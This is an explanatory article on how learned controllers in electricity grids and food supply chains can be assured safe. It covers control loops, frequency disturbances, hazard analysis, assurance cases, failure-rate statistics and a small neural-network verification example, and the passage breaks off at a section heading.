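# Assurance of AI Control in Power Grids and Food Supply Chains

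## How grids and food supply are controlled, and where learned controllers enter

Electric grids and food supply chains depend on automatic controllers that keep physical quantities within narrow limits. One controller holds a turbine's speed steady, another holds the temperature of milk in a dairy, and a third, a software program, orders tomorrow's bread for a supermarket. Engineers wrote the decision rules of most of these controllers by hand. In a learned controller, a computer fitted the decision rule to data or found it by trial and error. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will stay acceptably safe and reliable in stated conditions. It is harder to establish for learned controllers than for hand-written ones, and a failure in a grid or food supply chain can leave a region without power or put unsafe food on sale.

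How hard it is to assure a learned controller depends on what it does. Staff have days to notice a poor forecast of next week's electricity demand, but no time to catch a wrong command to a circuit breaker.

### The control loop

A control loop is a cycle in which a sensor measures a system, a controller computes a decision and an actuator changes the system. For example, a cold store should stay at 3 °C, but its probe reads 3.6 °C. The controller subtracts the set point, which is the wanted value, from the reading and finds an error of 0.6 °C. It uses that error to compute a higher compressor speed, the motor runs faster, the air cools, and the probe takes its next reading.

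The controller can correct the temperature without information about why the room warmed up. This is the great strength of feedback, but it also makes a loop dangerous when its measurements are wrong. If the probe has come loose and hangs in a warm corridor, the controller will keep cooling until the lettuce freezes. Late measurements also cause harm, because the controller corrects an error that has already gone, overshoots, and may make the whole system oscillate.

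Each loop has a safe operating envelope, the set of physical states (voltage, frequency, temperature, stock) in which the system must remain. Loops also nest, and a slow loop often has no valve or switch of its own and acts by choosing the set points of faster loops beneath it.

### The grid's loops, from milliseconds to a day

Protection relays are the fastest. A relay measures current and voltage on a line, compares them with thresholds chosen by an engineer, and opens a circuit breaker when the readings look like a short circuit. This takes from tens of milliseconds to about a tenth of a second. If the relay fails to trip, the fault can burn equipment and pull down the voltage around it. A relay can also trip when there is no fault, which disconnects a healthy line. The line's power then moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them, so a local error can grow into a blackout.

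Voltage and frequency control work in seconds. Regulators on generators, and increasingly the electronic converters of solar farms and batteries, raise or lower voltage locally. If voltage falls too far, motors stall and it can collapse, and if it rises too far, equipment disconnects to protect itself. Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnected grid and depends on the balance between generation and demand, falling when demand exceeds generation. Governors on turbines then open their valves, after which a central controller sends new set points to selected plants every few seconds until frequency returns to 50 Hz (60 Hz in North America).

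Dispatch runs about every five minutes, when an optimisation program finds the cheapest combination of plant outputs that meets demand without overloading a line. A mistake here reduces reserves or overloads equipment, and operators can often correct it by hand. Scheduling runs a day ahead and decides which plants should be on, because a large steam plant needs hours to start. A bad schedule causes a shortage the next evening, with rotating power cuts at worst.

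The N-1 rule applies across all of these loops. It requires the grid to stay within its safe operating limits after losing any one component, such as a line, transformer or generator. Operators check this with a computer simulation that starts from the grid's present state, removes each component in turn, and calculates the resulting flows and voltages. If any case exceeds the limits, operators change the dispatch before a real failure occurs.

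The rule covers only single losses because including combinations would add too many cases. The Texas grid has about 1,250 generating units, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by ERCOT, the operator that manages 90% of the state's load. That makes 1,250 possible single losses, but about 780,000 possible pairs. ERCOT already limits the scope of its real-time security studies because they take so long to run. Shortening such computations is one of the more attractive uses of machine learning. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports on models at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States that were trained on voltages, power and frequency. Hendrik Hamann of the laboratory credits them with speeding up grid studies by up to a thousandfold.

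The N-1 rule also assumes that components mostly fail one at a time, which may not hold for learned controllers. If a company installs the same trained model at two hundred battery sites, and one unusual input makes that model misbehave, the grid loses two hundred components at once.

### How little time a frequency disturbance leaves

When a large generator disconnects, customers still draw power. Before anyone reacts, the missing energy comes from the heavy spinning rotors of the remaining machines, which slow down as they supply it. Their resistance to this change in speed is the grid's inertia.

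Let S be the combined rating of the machines and H their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the stored energy alone could supply full rated power. The stored energy is then H·S. Energy of rotation grows with the square of speed, so a small change in frequency of Δf changes the store by 2·H·S·Δf/f0, where f0 is the normal frequency. The store drains at the rate of the missing power ΔP. Putting the two together gives the initial rate of fall:

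rate = ΔP · f0 / (2 · H · S)

If the grid loses 5% of its capacity, H is 3 seconds and f0 is 50 Hz, frequency falls at 0.05 × 50 / 6, or about 0.42 Hz per second. It would reach 49 Hz after about 2.4 seconds if nothing responded. At that frequency, relays on the continental European grid begin cutting off customers automatically to keep the rest supplied. The time is short because the fall from 50 to 49 Hz releases only about 4% of the stored energy.

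Real grids respond to an imbalance, so the formula holds only for the first moments, but it still gives the right scale. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, analysed the most serious recent disturbances on the continental system and found rates of 0.5 to 1 Hz per second at an imbalance of 20%, the most that present plants and protection can handle. Its simulations of future markets imply that the grid must withstand 2 Hz per second at an imbalance of 40%, which would use up that 1 Hz in half a second. Ordinary disturbances are far milder. In one event described in ENTSO-E's *Frequency Measurement Requirements and Usage*, frequency fell by 0.04 Hz at 0.010 to 0.015 Hz per second, about thirty to forty times slower than in the worked example.

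A controller also has to measure before it can act. In another recording in the same document, instruments reported every 100 milliseconds. At that rate, a controller would get 24 readings in the 2.4 seconds of the example and five in the half second of the harsher case. Protection schemes depend on these readings. Systems that use the rate of change of frequency include automatic load shedding, wide-area protection and the relays that detect when part of the network has become an electrical island (Gutiérrez-Florensa, Sanniti and colleagues, 2025).

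The time available is shrinking because grids are losing inertia. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics and add no inertia unless someone programs them to imitate it. ENTSO-E's *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021) projects a steady decline in stored rotational energy from 2025 to 2040. If H in the example falls from 3 to 2 seconds, the time available falls from 2.4 seconds to 1.6. *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability Needs*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, concludes that power has to arrive faster to stop the fall in frequency. Only machines can act in the first two seconds after the event, and human operators come in afterwards. In EirGrid's *RoCoF Alternative Solutions Project Phase 2 Report*, the Irish operators describe their task as restoring balance in the seconds and minutes after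 the event.

### Food's loops, from a second to a week

Food supply has no shared quantity that links every site, as frequency does in a power grid. Its control loops are mostly slower, and a failure usually stays within one building or truck. Failures can also stay hidden for days, which almost never happens with electricity.

Heat treatment requires fast control. In a continuous pasteuriser, milk passes through a heat exchanger and then a holding tube that keeps it hot for a fixed time, typically at 72 °C for 15 seconds. Food-safety rules treat this temperature and time as a critical limit. One control loop adjusts the hot water to hold the temperature. A second, simpler loop monitors a thermometer at the end of the tube and, when the reading drops too low, switches a valve within about a second to send the milk back to the start. If the valve loses power, a spring moves it to the same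 return position. If both loops fail, bacteria survive in milk that looks and tastes normal, and the product may reach thousands of kitchens before anyone falls ill.

That spring-loaded valve illustrates a difference between the two sectors. A dairy can stop safely, wasting some milk, but a grid has no equivalent safe state because switching it off is itself the disaster.

Greenhouse climate control works on a timescale of minutes. Sensors measure temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and light, and the controller adjusts heating pipes, roof vents, screens, lamps and irrigation valves. The variables affect one another. For example, opening a vent to lower humidity also lets out heat and carbon dioxide. A heating failure on a freezing night can kill a crop in hours. Smaller errors, such as air that stays slightly too damp for two weeks, show up later as fungal disease or a poor harvest.

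Food in refrigerated storage and transport warms slowly because its mass absorbs a lot of heat. Assume a trailer holds 20 tonnes of chilled food, each kilogram of which absorbs 3.6 kilojoules per degree of warming, and 1.5 kilowatts of heat leaks in through the walls. If the refrigeration unit stops, the load takes 20,000 × 3.6 / 1.5 = 48,000 seconds, or about 13 hours, to warm by one degree on average. But the air and the boxes nearest the door warm much sooner, and fresh produce gives off heat of its own. Even so, the time margin is thousands of times longer than in the frequency example. Warming can spoil the food and, where dangerous bacteria multiply, cause illness.

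Automatic reordering is also a control loop, with the till as the sensor, an ordering program as the controller and a delivery truck as the actuator. Suppose a shop sells 40 cartons of milk a day, orders every evening and waits two days for delivery. Stock and outstanding orders must together cover three days of sales, so the program tops them up to 120 cartons plus a reserve of 30. If sales jump to 60 a day, the 150 cartons run out halfway through the third day, before the first corrected order arrives. If the program then orders too much, the shop throws milk away the week after. When many shops do this at once, orders to the warehouse and the dairy that supplies it swing much more than the amount of milk people drink.

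### Four degrees of authority

A trained model can sit in any of these loops without controlling anything. What matters for safety is how far its output reaches before a person or an older mechanism can stop it. Four degrees are worth keeping apart:

- forecast: the model predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's demand
- advice: it recommends an action, and an operator takes or rejects it
- set points: it changes the targets of conventional controllers, within limits that engineers have fixed
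- direct control: it commands the actuator itself

Most current use in electricity is at the first two. ERCOT uses learned tools to forecast how much charge Texas's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, the next day and the next week. Each one averages seven kinds of statistical model, and a neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports a similar pattern among utilities generally, which mainly use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs.

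The next step is advising operators, and much of the research effort goes into it. CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, convened a working group in 2022 on machine learning in network operation, partly because control-room staff face more data and alarms than they can absorb. In the United States, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing tools that would help operators choose, for instance, which lines to switch off during a wildfire. The tools are meant to augment human oversight, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

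The best-known examples of set-point control are on the customer's side of the meter. The research institute RAND describes software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to hold temperatures with less energy. In a simulation of one very cold European week, the software more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Industry is moving in the same direction. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* describes plant models that correct themselves in real time and can shift the electricity use of light industry, which usually includes food processing, as power prices change.

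Direct control by learned systems is rare outside research, but learned controllers run part of the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. For grids, the usual candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, mostly in simulation, and keeps the behaviour that earns the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) cites studies of its use for voltage, frequency and battery control, and lists safety constraints, the huge number of trials needed for training, and rare but critical emergencies as obstacles to practical use. Xie, in *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, states that such agents now regulate frequency and voltage in real time. But the same review finds that the studies rely on offline accuracy and a limited set of simulated scenarios, so it seems to describe research more than working grids.

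Forecasting and advice are far more common than direct control. Verdantix's *Market Insight* reaches that conclusion about grid operations, and Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports the IEA's judgement that deployment across the energy industry remains slow and fragmented. By contrast, S&P Global (2026), drawing on a survey of staff at utilities and oil and gas companies, describes adoption across the energy business as aggressive and wide-ranging, though not always well planned and with mixed results so far.

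A model's degree of authority depends on how its output is used, whatever its makers call it. A demand forecast in a grid control room goes to a person. In an automatic food reordering system, the same kind of forecast becomes an order for 150 cartons of milk without human review, so the model that produces it has in effect the third or fourth degree of authority.

Authority is also separate from position in the plant. Engineers describe position with the Purdue model, which sorts industrial equipment into levels from the physical process up to the office. The table follows the version in guidance on AI for industrial systems by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, and adds examples from power grids and food supply chains.

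| Level | What sits there | Grid example | Food example | Typical learned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Circuit breaker | Thermometer, valve | None; a source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Protection relay | Pasteuriser controller | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Substation control screen | Control screen of a bottling line | Early warning of equipment faults |
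| 3 | Supervision of a site or region | Control centre | Factory-wide production system | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Market and planning systems | Ordering and logistics | Language models and agents, analysis of exported data |

A model at level 1 that only raises an alarm has less authority than one at level 4 that places orders. In protection engineering, for example, IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* lists among its emerging applications the detection of faults that draw too little current to trigger ordinary relays. This detection runs in the fast control loops, but it is harmless until someone connects its output to a breaker.

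Some models are too slow for some control loops. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) covers heating and cooling in buildings, which uses much the same machinery as a greenhouse or a cold store, and finds that agents built on language models take seconds to minutes to respond. That delay is tolerable for a cold store but too long for controlling grid frequency. Small neural networks can produce an output in well under a millisecond, and the obstacle to using them is trust.

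### Why older safety practice does not transfer easily

According to Xie, grid safety has traditionally relied on coordinated protection, operating limits, redundancy, contingency studies and deterministic rules. Food plants similarly rely on fixed limits and written procedures. These practices support both verification, which checks whether a system meets its written specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification or model fits the real world and the real need. For example, a pasteuriser controller passes verification if it is specified to hold milk at 72 °C for 15 seconds and always does so. If the plant switches to cream, which needs more heat, the controller still meets its specification but fails validation because the specification is wrong for cream.

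A learned controller is harder to verify because it has no written decision rule to inspect. An engineer can read the line of code that opens a breaker below 49 Hz and work out every case in which it will act. A neural network's rule is spread across thousands or millions of numbers, none of which means much alone. ERCOT attributes its slow adoption partly to this and hopes that explanation methods will help, some of which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. These methods help an operator judge one recommendation but guarantee nothing about the next. Written rules can also fail. For example, some errors could escape ERCOT's existing rule-based detector of faulty market prices for more than six months.

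Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a learned controller was trained on and those it meets in use, complicates validation. A year of grid data in five-minute steps holds about 105,000 records, and an emergency that comes once in ten years is probably in none of them. RAND warns of erratic decisions in such conditions, for instance during a natural disaster. Gradual change also causes distribution shift, since a frequency controller trained on today's grid will meet faster disturbances as inertia declines. An ordering model trained on ordinary weeks will likewise meet a heatwave or a rival's closure. According to guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, changes to a production process can have the same effect, so even a new recipe or packaging line may cause a shift.

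The natural remedy is to retrain, and ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously because the grid keeps changing. This is routine maintenance for a forecast, but retraining a controller produces a new decision rule. The records needed to compare the new rule with the old one are often missing. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. An engineer who changes one threshold in a relay can work out which trips will differ, but retraining may slightly change every output of a controller, so tests run before retraining don't establish how the new version will behave.

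## What must be shown before a learned controller is trusted

Before engineers can test a controller, they have to decide which results would count as dangerous. Xie argues that the accuracy scores common in grid research aren't enough to decide this, because they don't measure what an error does to voltage, frequency or reserves. A forecast that is off by 2% on average may be off by 20% on the one evening when reserves are thin. Similarly, a food inspector who knows only that a cold store averages 3 °C knows little about its warmest pallet.

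### From a loss to a measurable limit

Hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a method that suits controllers well because it treats every system as a set of control loops. The analyst first lists the losses, which are outcomes the people concerned would find unacceptable, such as illness or a power cut. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Designers must have some control over a hazard. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, which is a condition the system must meet.

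The analyst then draws the control loops and asks how each command could cause a hazard. There are four ways: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. The last step is to look for causes, which need not include a broken part. A car ferry service in Washington State once came to a standstill, with every device working as designed, because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car moving with its engine off. Leveson and Thomas report that their method finds all the accident scenarios that older methods find and many more, though they are judging their own method.

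The example here is a refrigerated warehouse, with assumed figures. Its compressors normally draw 300 kW. The food-safety plan requires all food to stay at or below 5 °C, and the salads stored there freeze below 0 °C. A learned controller chooses the temperature set points, cooling more when electricity is cheap and less when it is expensive. The owner has also sold a reserve to the grid operator. On request, the warehouse cuts its power by 200 kW within 30 seconds and holds the cut for an hour, during which the food warms by about 0.3 °C.

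The losses are people falling ill and customers losing power. The corresponding hazards are food above 5 °C and a reserve that is unavailable when the grid operator requests it. The table applies the four questions to the command to cut power.

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Limit that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The grid operator requests a cut and the compressors keep running | Power falls by 200 kW within 30 seconds of a request |
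| The controller gives it when it should not | Cooling stops while the warmest pallet is close to 5 °C | A cut starts only if the warmest pallet would still be below 5 °C an hour later |
| The timing is wrong | The controller predicts a request and cuts early, so no power is left to cut when the request comes | At least 200 kW that can be switched off keeps running in every hour sold as reserve |
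| The duration is wrong | The cut ends after 40 minutes, or lasts three hours | The cut lasts 60 minutes, after which power returns by at most 50 kW a minute |

The gradual return matters because many warehouses restarting at the same moment would give the grid a second shock.

On a hot afternoon, the food limit and the grid limit can conflict. Suppose the warehouse doors have been opening all day, the warmest pallet is at 4.8 °C, and the grid operator requests a 200 kW cut in demand. If the controller makes the cut, the food passes 5 °C within the hour. If it doesn't, the grid goes without the 200 kW reduction. One warehouse makes no difference to a large grid, but five hundred with the same controller and the same weather would fail to deliver 100 MW of cuts, probably just as air conditioning drives demand to its peak.

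By then it is too late to satisfy both limits, so the requirement has to apply earlier, when the warehouse offers reserve. The warehouse may sell reserve for an hour only if its food could withstand a full cut in that hour, and it must withdraw the offer while the grid operator still has time to buy reserve elsewhere. If a request comes anyway, food takes priority, and the temperature at which cooling must override the request depends on how fast the food warms.

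These limits need stated operating conditions. For the warehouse, they might be outdoor temperatures up to 38 °C, deliveries no warmer than 5 °C, at most two requests a day and at least nine of ten probes working. Outside that range, a fallback controller takes over. The search for causes often adds to this list. For instance, a learned controller may estimate food temperature from air temperature, which works until a truck delivers ten tonnes of yoghurt at 8 °C. The air stays cold, so the estimate stays low even though no component has failed. The warehouse needs a probe in the delivered food, or a rule that staff measure the food's temperature at the door.

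Experience from aviation suggests that safety requirements deserve more effort than they usually get. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes no accident of a modern aircraft to software that departed from its safety requirements, and traces the failures instead to requirements that were wrong or incomplete. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the requirements did not cover a fault in a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow.

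### Critical limits in food and their counterparts on the grid

Food businesses follow a similar procedure called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The international version appears in *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969, last revised in 2022), part of the Codex Alimentarius food code. A business lists the hazards, which are harmful agents such as bacteria or metal fragments, and identifies the critical control points, the steps where control is essential. For each point, it sets a critical limit, monitors whether the process stays within that limit, and decides in advance what to do when it doesn't. The business also checks that the whole plan works and keeps records.

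A critical limit is the measured value that separates acceptable from unacceptable food. For milk, 72 °C for 15 seconds and 63 °C for 30 minutes are both accepted limits. The concern is live bacteria, but laboratory tests for them take too long to steer a process. NACMCF's *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), written by a committee that advises the US government on microbes in food, therefore recommends monitoring physical and chemical quantities instead. Someone must first validate the limit by showing that the heat treatment kills the bacteria in that product. After that, a thermometer and a known flow rate are enough to monitor the process. Milk held at 71 °C for 15 seconds has missed the limit, and Newslow and Schmidt class food made during such a deviation as unsafe or potentially unsafe, even if nobody has found bacteria in it.

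This arrangement is a good model for learned controllers because it gives an inspector a yes-or-no test that doesn't depend on how the controller reached its decision. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems in general, in which a system should gain authority only when each safety property has a measurable signal, a prepared response and a person responsible. In a pasteuriser, these are the thermometer, the valve that sends milk back and the operator who signs the record.

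Grid limits are harder to turn into a yes-or-no test, because most of them allow short deviations. The European standard for public electricity supply, EN 50160, requires the voltage at a customer's connection, averaged over ten minutes, to stay within 10% of its nominal value for 95% of each week. The voltage can therefore be outside that range for up to about eight hours a week. In continental Europe, frequency normally stays within 0.05 Hz of 50 Hz, and operators hold enough reserve for it to settle within 0.2 Hz of 50 Hz after the largest loss they plan for. A requirement on a grid controller must therefore state how far a quantity may deviate and for how long.

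Responsibility is also harder to assign in a grid than in a dairy. One pasteuriser determines whether its milk reaches 72 °C, while grid frequency depends on every plant and customer at once. No single warehouse can keep frequency above 49.8 Hz, so the grid operator has to give each site a share of the task, such as 200 kW within 30 seconds, and check that the shares still add up to enough when many sites fail for the same reason. A dairy can also hold back a doubtful batch, but a grid operator has no such option because customers use electricity as it is generated.

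### The assurance case

Once the limits are set, someone must argue that the system will stay within them. An assurance case presents that argument as a structure of claims, each supported by smaller claims or by evidence such as measurements and test results. The top claim for the warehouse might be that its learned controller never causes food to exceed 5 °C within the stated operating conditions. Three smaller claims support it: the probes show the temperature of the warmest pallet, a separate thermostat restores full cooling in time whatever the learned controller commands, and full cooling is strong enough on the hottest day. A temperature survey supports the first claim. Engineers can test the second by deliberately sending bad commands and recording what happens. The measured capacity of the compressors supports the third. The assurance case also includes the reasons these three claims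 together are enough to establish the top claim.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. Suppose staff did the temperature survey in March, when the store was half empty. In December, pallets stacked to the ceiling block the airflow, and the warmest spot moves to a corner without a probe. The owner can repeat the survey in a full store, forbid high stacking, or restrict the claim to a half-empty store. If an assurance case lists no defeaters, probably nobody looked hard for them. The people who write the case usually want approval, so outsiders should do at least part of the search.

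### Trusting the surrounding system

Safety in this example depends mostly on the thermostat and hardly at all on the learned controller. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this kind of design, which places little or no trust in the learned part and surrounds it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards that check its actions and step in when necessary. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for networks with millions or billions of learned weights. The other approach they discuss is to establish that the AI component is itself trustworthy, and they accept that many real systems will need some of both.

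The approach works best when the guard can observe the danger without using machine learning. A conventional navigation system can detect whether a drone has left its permitted airspace. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard must recognise pedestrians, which takes the same kind of learned perception it is meant to check. Grids and cold stores mostly resemble the drone, because ordinary instruments measure temperature, voltage and frequency directly. But no instrument can measure whether a grid would survive the loss of its largest line, so a guard for that limit needs a model of the grid, and that model needs its own supporting evidence.

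Adding a second learned model as a guard provides less protection than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million demands. But Bloomfield and Rushby see no practical way to demonstrate independence and no strong reasons to believe in it. A situation that is difficult for one model is often difficult for the other.

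A nuclear plant has layered protection, in which a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system keeps it within its operating limits, and a shutdown system acts as the last resort. A dairy's return valve is a similar last resort. On a grid, the guard must be fail-operational, meaning that after rejecting an action it hands over to a fallback controller that keeps the power flowing. This makes the trusted part of the system larger and harder to understand, so the case for guards is weaker for grids than for food.

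### How rare dangerous failures have to be

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For functions that act continuously or more than once a year, it sets a rate of dangerous failures per hour. For those called on once a year or less, it sets the probability of failing when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
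|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between levels 1 and 2, amounts to one failure in about 114 years at a single warehouse, but nearly nine a year across a thousand warehouses.

### What failure-free running proves

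Suppose a controller has run for T hours without a dangerous failure, and that such failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still believable, ask which λ would leave only a 5% chance of so clean a record:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

If a controller runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of dangerous failures is below about 3/T per hour. Showing a rate below one per million hours therefore takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 340 years. A failure-free year at one warehouse is only 8,760 hours, which rules out only rates above about three dangerous failures a year.

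Running 340 warehouses for a year gives the same total, provided they run the same version of the controller in comparable conditions. But hours without an emergency add little evidence if the danger arises only in emergencies. For a function that acts on demand, the bound on the failure probability is roughly 3 divided by the number of demands, so showing that it is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 emergencies, or 300 years on a grid that has ten a year.

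The same arithmetic supports the use of guards. Suppose the learned controller would let food warm dangerously once a year, but an independent thermostat misses only one such event in 100. Unsafe food then gets through about once a century, which is close to one failure per million hours. Showing that the thermostat fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 demands without a failure, which engineers can stage on a test rig in a few weeks. This calculation depends on the thermostat being independent of the controller. If both read the same probe and it comes loose, both will be wrong.

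Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates because it would take an infeasible number of hours. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the point to robots, whose worst failures are too rare to observe in any realistic trial. Bloomfield and Rushby state that after n hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without failure is about even. If all failure rates seem equally likely at the start, the chance of surviving t more hours after n hours without failure is n/(n + t), which is one half when t equals n. Airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, so they would need about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

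### Adding earlier evidence to the count

Airliners are certified with good reason. Their engineers have evidence besides test results, since they designed the software, reviewed it and checked it against its requirements. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with testing. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete statement of how likely each possible failure rate is, which nobody can honestly supply. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes the conservative version, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 95% confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. The calculation then uses the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

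Let p be the assessor's confidence that there are no faults, and let u be the chance that a faulty version would have survived the test anyway. The system now has to run ten times as long as the test lasted. A faulty version survives the test and this longer period with probability u¹¹, so the chance of success, given a clean test, is:

(p + (1 − p) · u¹¹) / (p + (1 − p) · u)

Because u is unknown, the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest chance of success. With p at 95%, that value is about 0.78, and the chance of success is still 96%. Without any prior knowledge, the earlier formula gives about 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat n failure-free hours as grounds to expect another 10n, if the earlier assurance was strong.

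Almost all of that 96% comes from the 95% used for p. With p at 70%, the figure used for a reactor protection system in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the result drops to 77%. The method therefore depends on good grounds for p, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that learned components may not qualify for it. High accuracy on test data is poor evidence that no dangerous input exists. A simple guard can qualify because engineers can review all of it.

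Bootstrapping reduces the testing further, because a new system initially needs assurance only for its first period of use. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a few copies run for a total of 100,000 hours in the first year. With strong prior assurance, 10,000 hours of testing would cover that year, and each successful year then supports a larger fleet in the next. Ten warehouses could complete the 10,000 hours in six weeks. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes the same argument for aircraft, where about 1,000 test flights come before a lifetime of perhaps a hundred million flights or more. The plan depends on starting small, because a company that installs a new controller at every site at once skips the stage meant to reveal its faults while they affect few sites.

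*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that no single set of assumptions is the most conservative for every question, so an assessor who borrows a set from a different question may be too optimistic. Most of the calculations also treat each test as independent, but consecutive hours in a cold store are nearly repeats of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* allows for this and finds an odd result: if the software certainly contains some fault, a very long run of successes can eventually lower confidence in it. One way to understand this is that near-identical tests would also produce an unbroken run of successes.

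### When the controller or its surroundings change

These counts hold only if the system and its conditions stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much old evidence is worth after a change. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven through a winter and now faces summer, with an assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 90%, and further winter driving adds very little. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

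That is a favourable case, because the software stayed the same and the new season was probably easier. A warehouse controller going from winter into summer faces harder conditions, so its owner lacks those grounds for carrying the winter record forward. Retraining changes the controller itself, a case that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work. Unless the owner has good reason to believe the new version is no worse than the old one, the cautious course is to restart the count. In food law, *General Principles of Food Hygiene* similarly calls for a review after any significant change to a process or its equipment, and retraining a controller is arguably a significant change to both.

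All of this depends on sufficiently detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor whose log records errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. Claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. It is also hard to tell whether an intervention was needed. If the warehouse thermostat restores cooling and the food stays cold, the log alone doesn't show whether the food would have warmed without the intervention. Someone has to reconstruct that from the temperatures recorded beforehand.

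If the guard is not retrained, more of its test record still applies after the learned controller changes, which is another reason to place trust in the guard. But a new controller may drive the store into states that the old one never reached, such as a deep cut just after a warm delivery. The thermostat's 300 successful tests are evidence about those states only if the tests included them.

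## Mathematical proofs about learned controllers

A proof can cover every situation in a stated region, not just those that occurred in a test. This includes emergencies too rare to observe thousands of times. A proof usually shows that for every input in the region, the controller's output stays within a limit. On a grid, the region might be every combination of customer demands between 60% and 100% of their maximum, and the limit might be that no generator receives a set point above its capacity. A stronger claim concerns the trajectory, the sequence of states that follows as the controller acts repeatedly. An example is the claim that food that starts below 4 °C never goes above 5 °C.

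Such proofs are possible because training ends with a fixed set of numbers. The trained neural network is then an ordinary formula, very long but built from simple steps, so a computer can work out how large its output can get.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks in this section are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Here is a network with two of them, for inputs x from 0 to 1:

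y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose y is the power command to a battery, as a fraction of its rating, and the command must never exceed 0.8. The simplest method finds the range of each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the limit, because 1 is more than 0.8. The upper bound combines the first term's value at x = 1 with the second term's value when x is 0.5 or less, and x can't be both at once.

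Splitting the range of x at 0.5 removes the problem. Below 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero, so y = x, which runs from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5), which is always 0.5. The exact range of y is therefore 0 to 0.5, so the controller always stays within the limit of 0.8. The interval calculation without the split was too imprecise to show this.

### Two methods for larger networks

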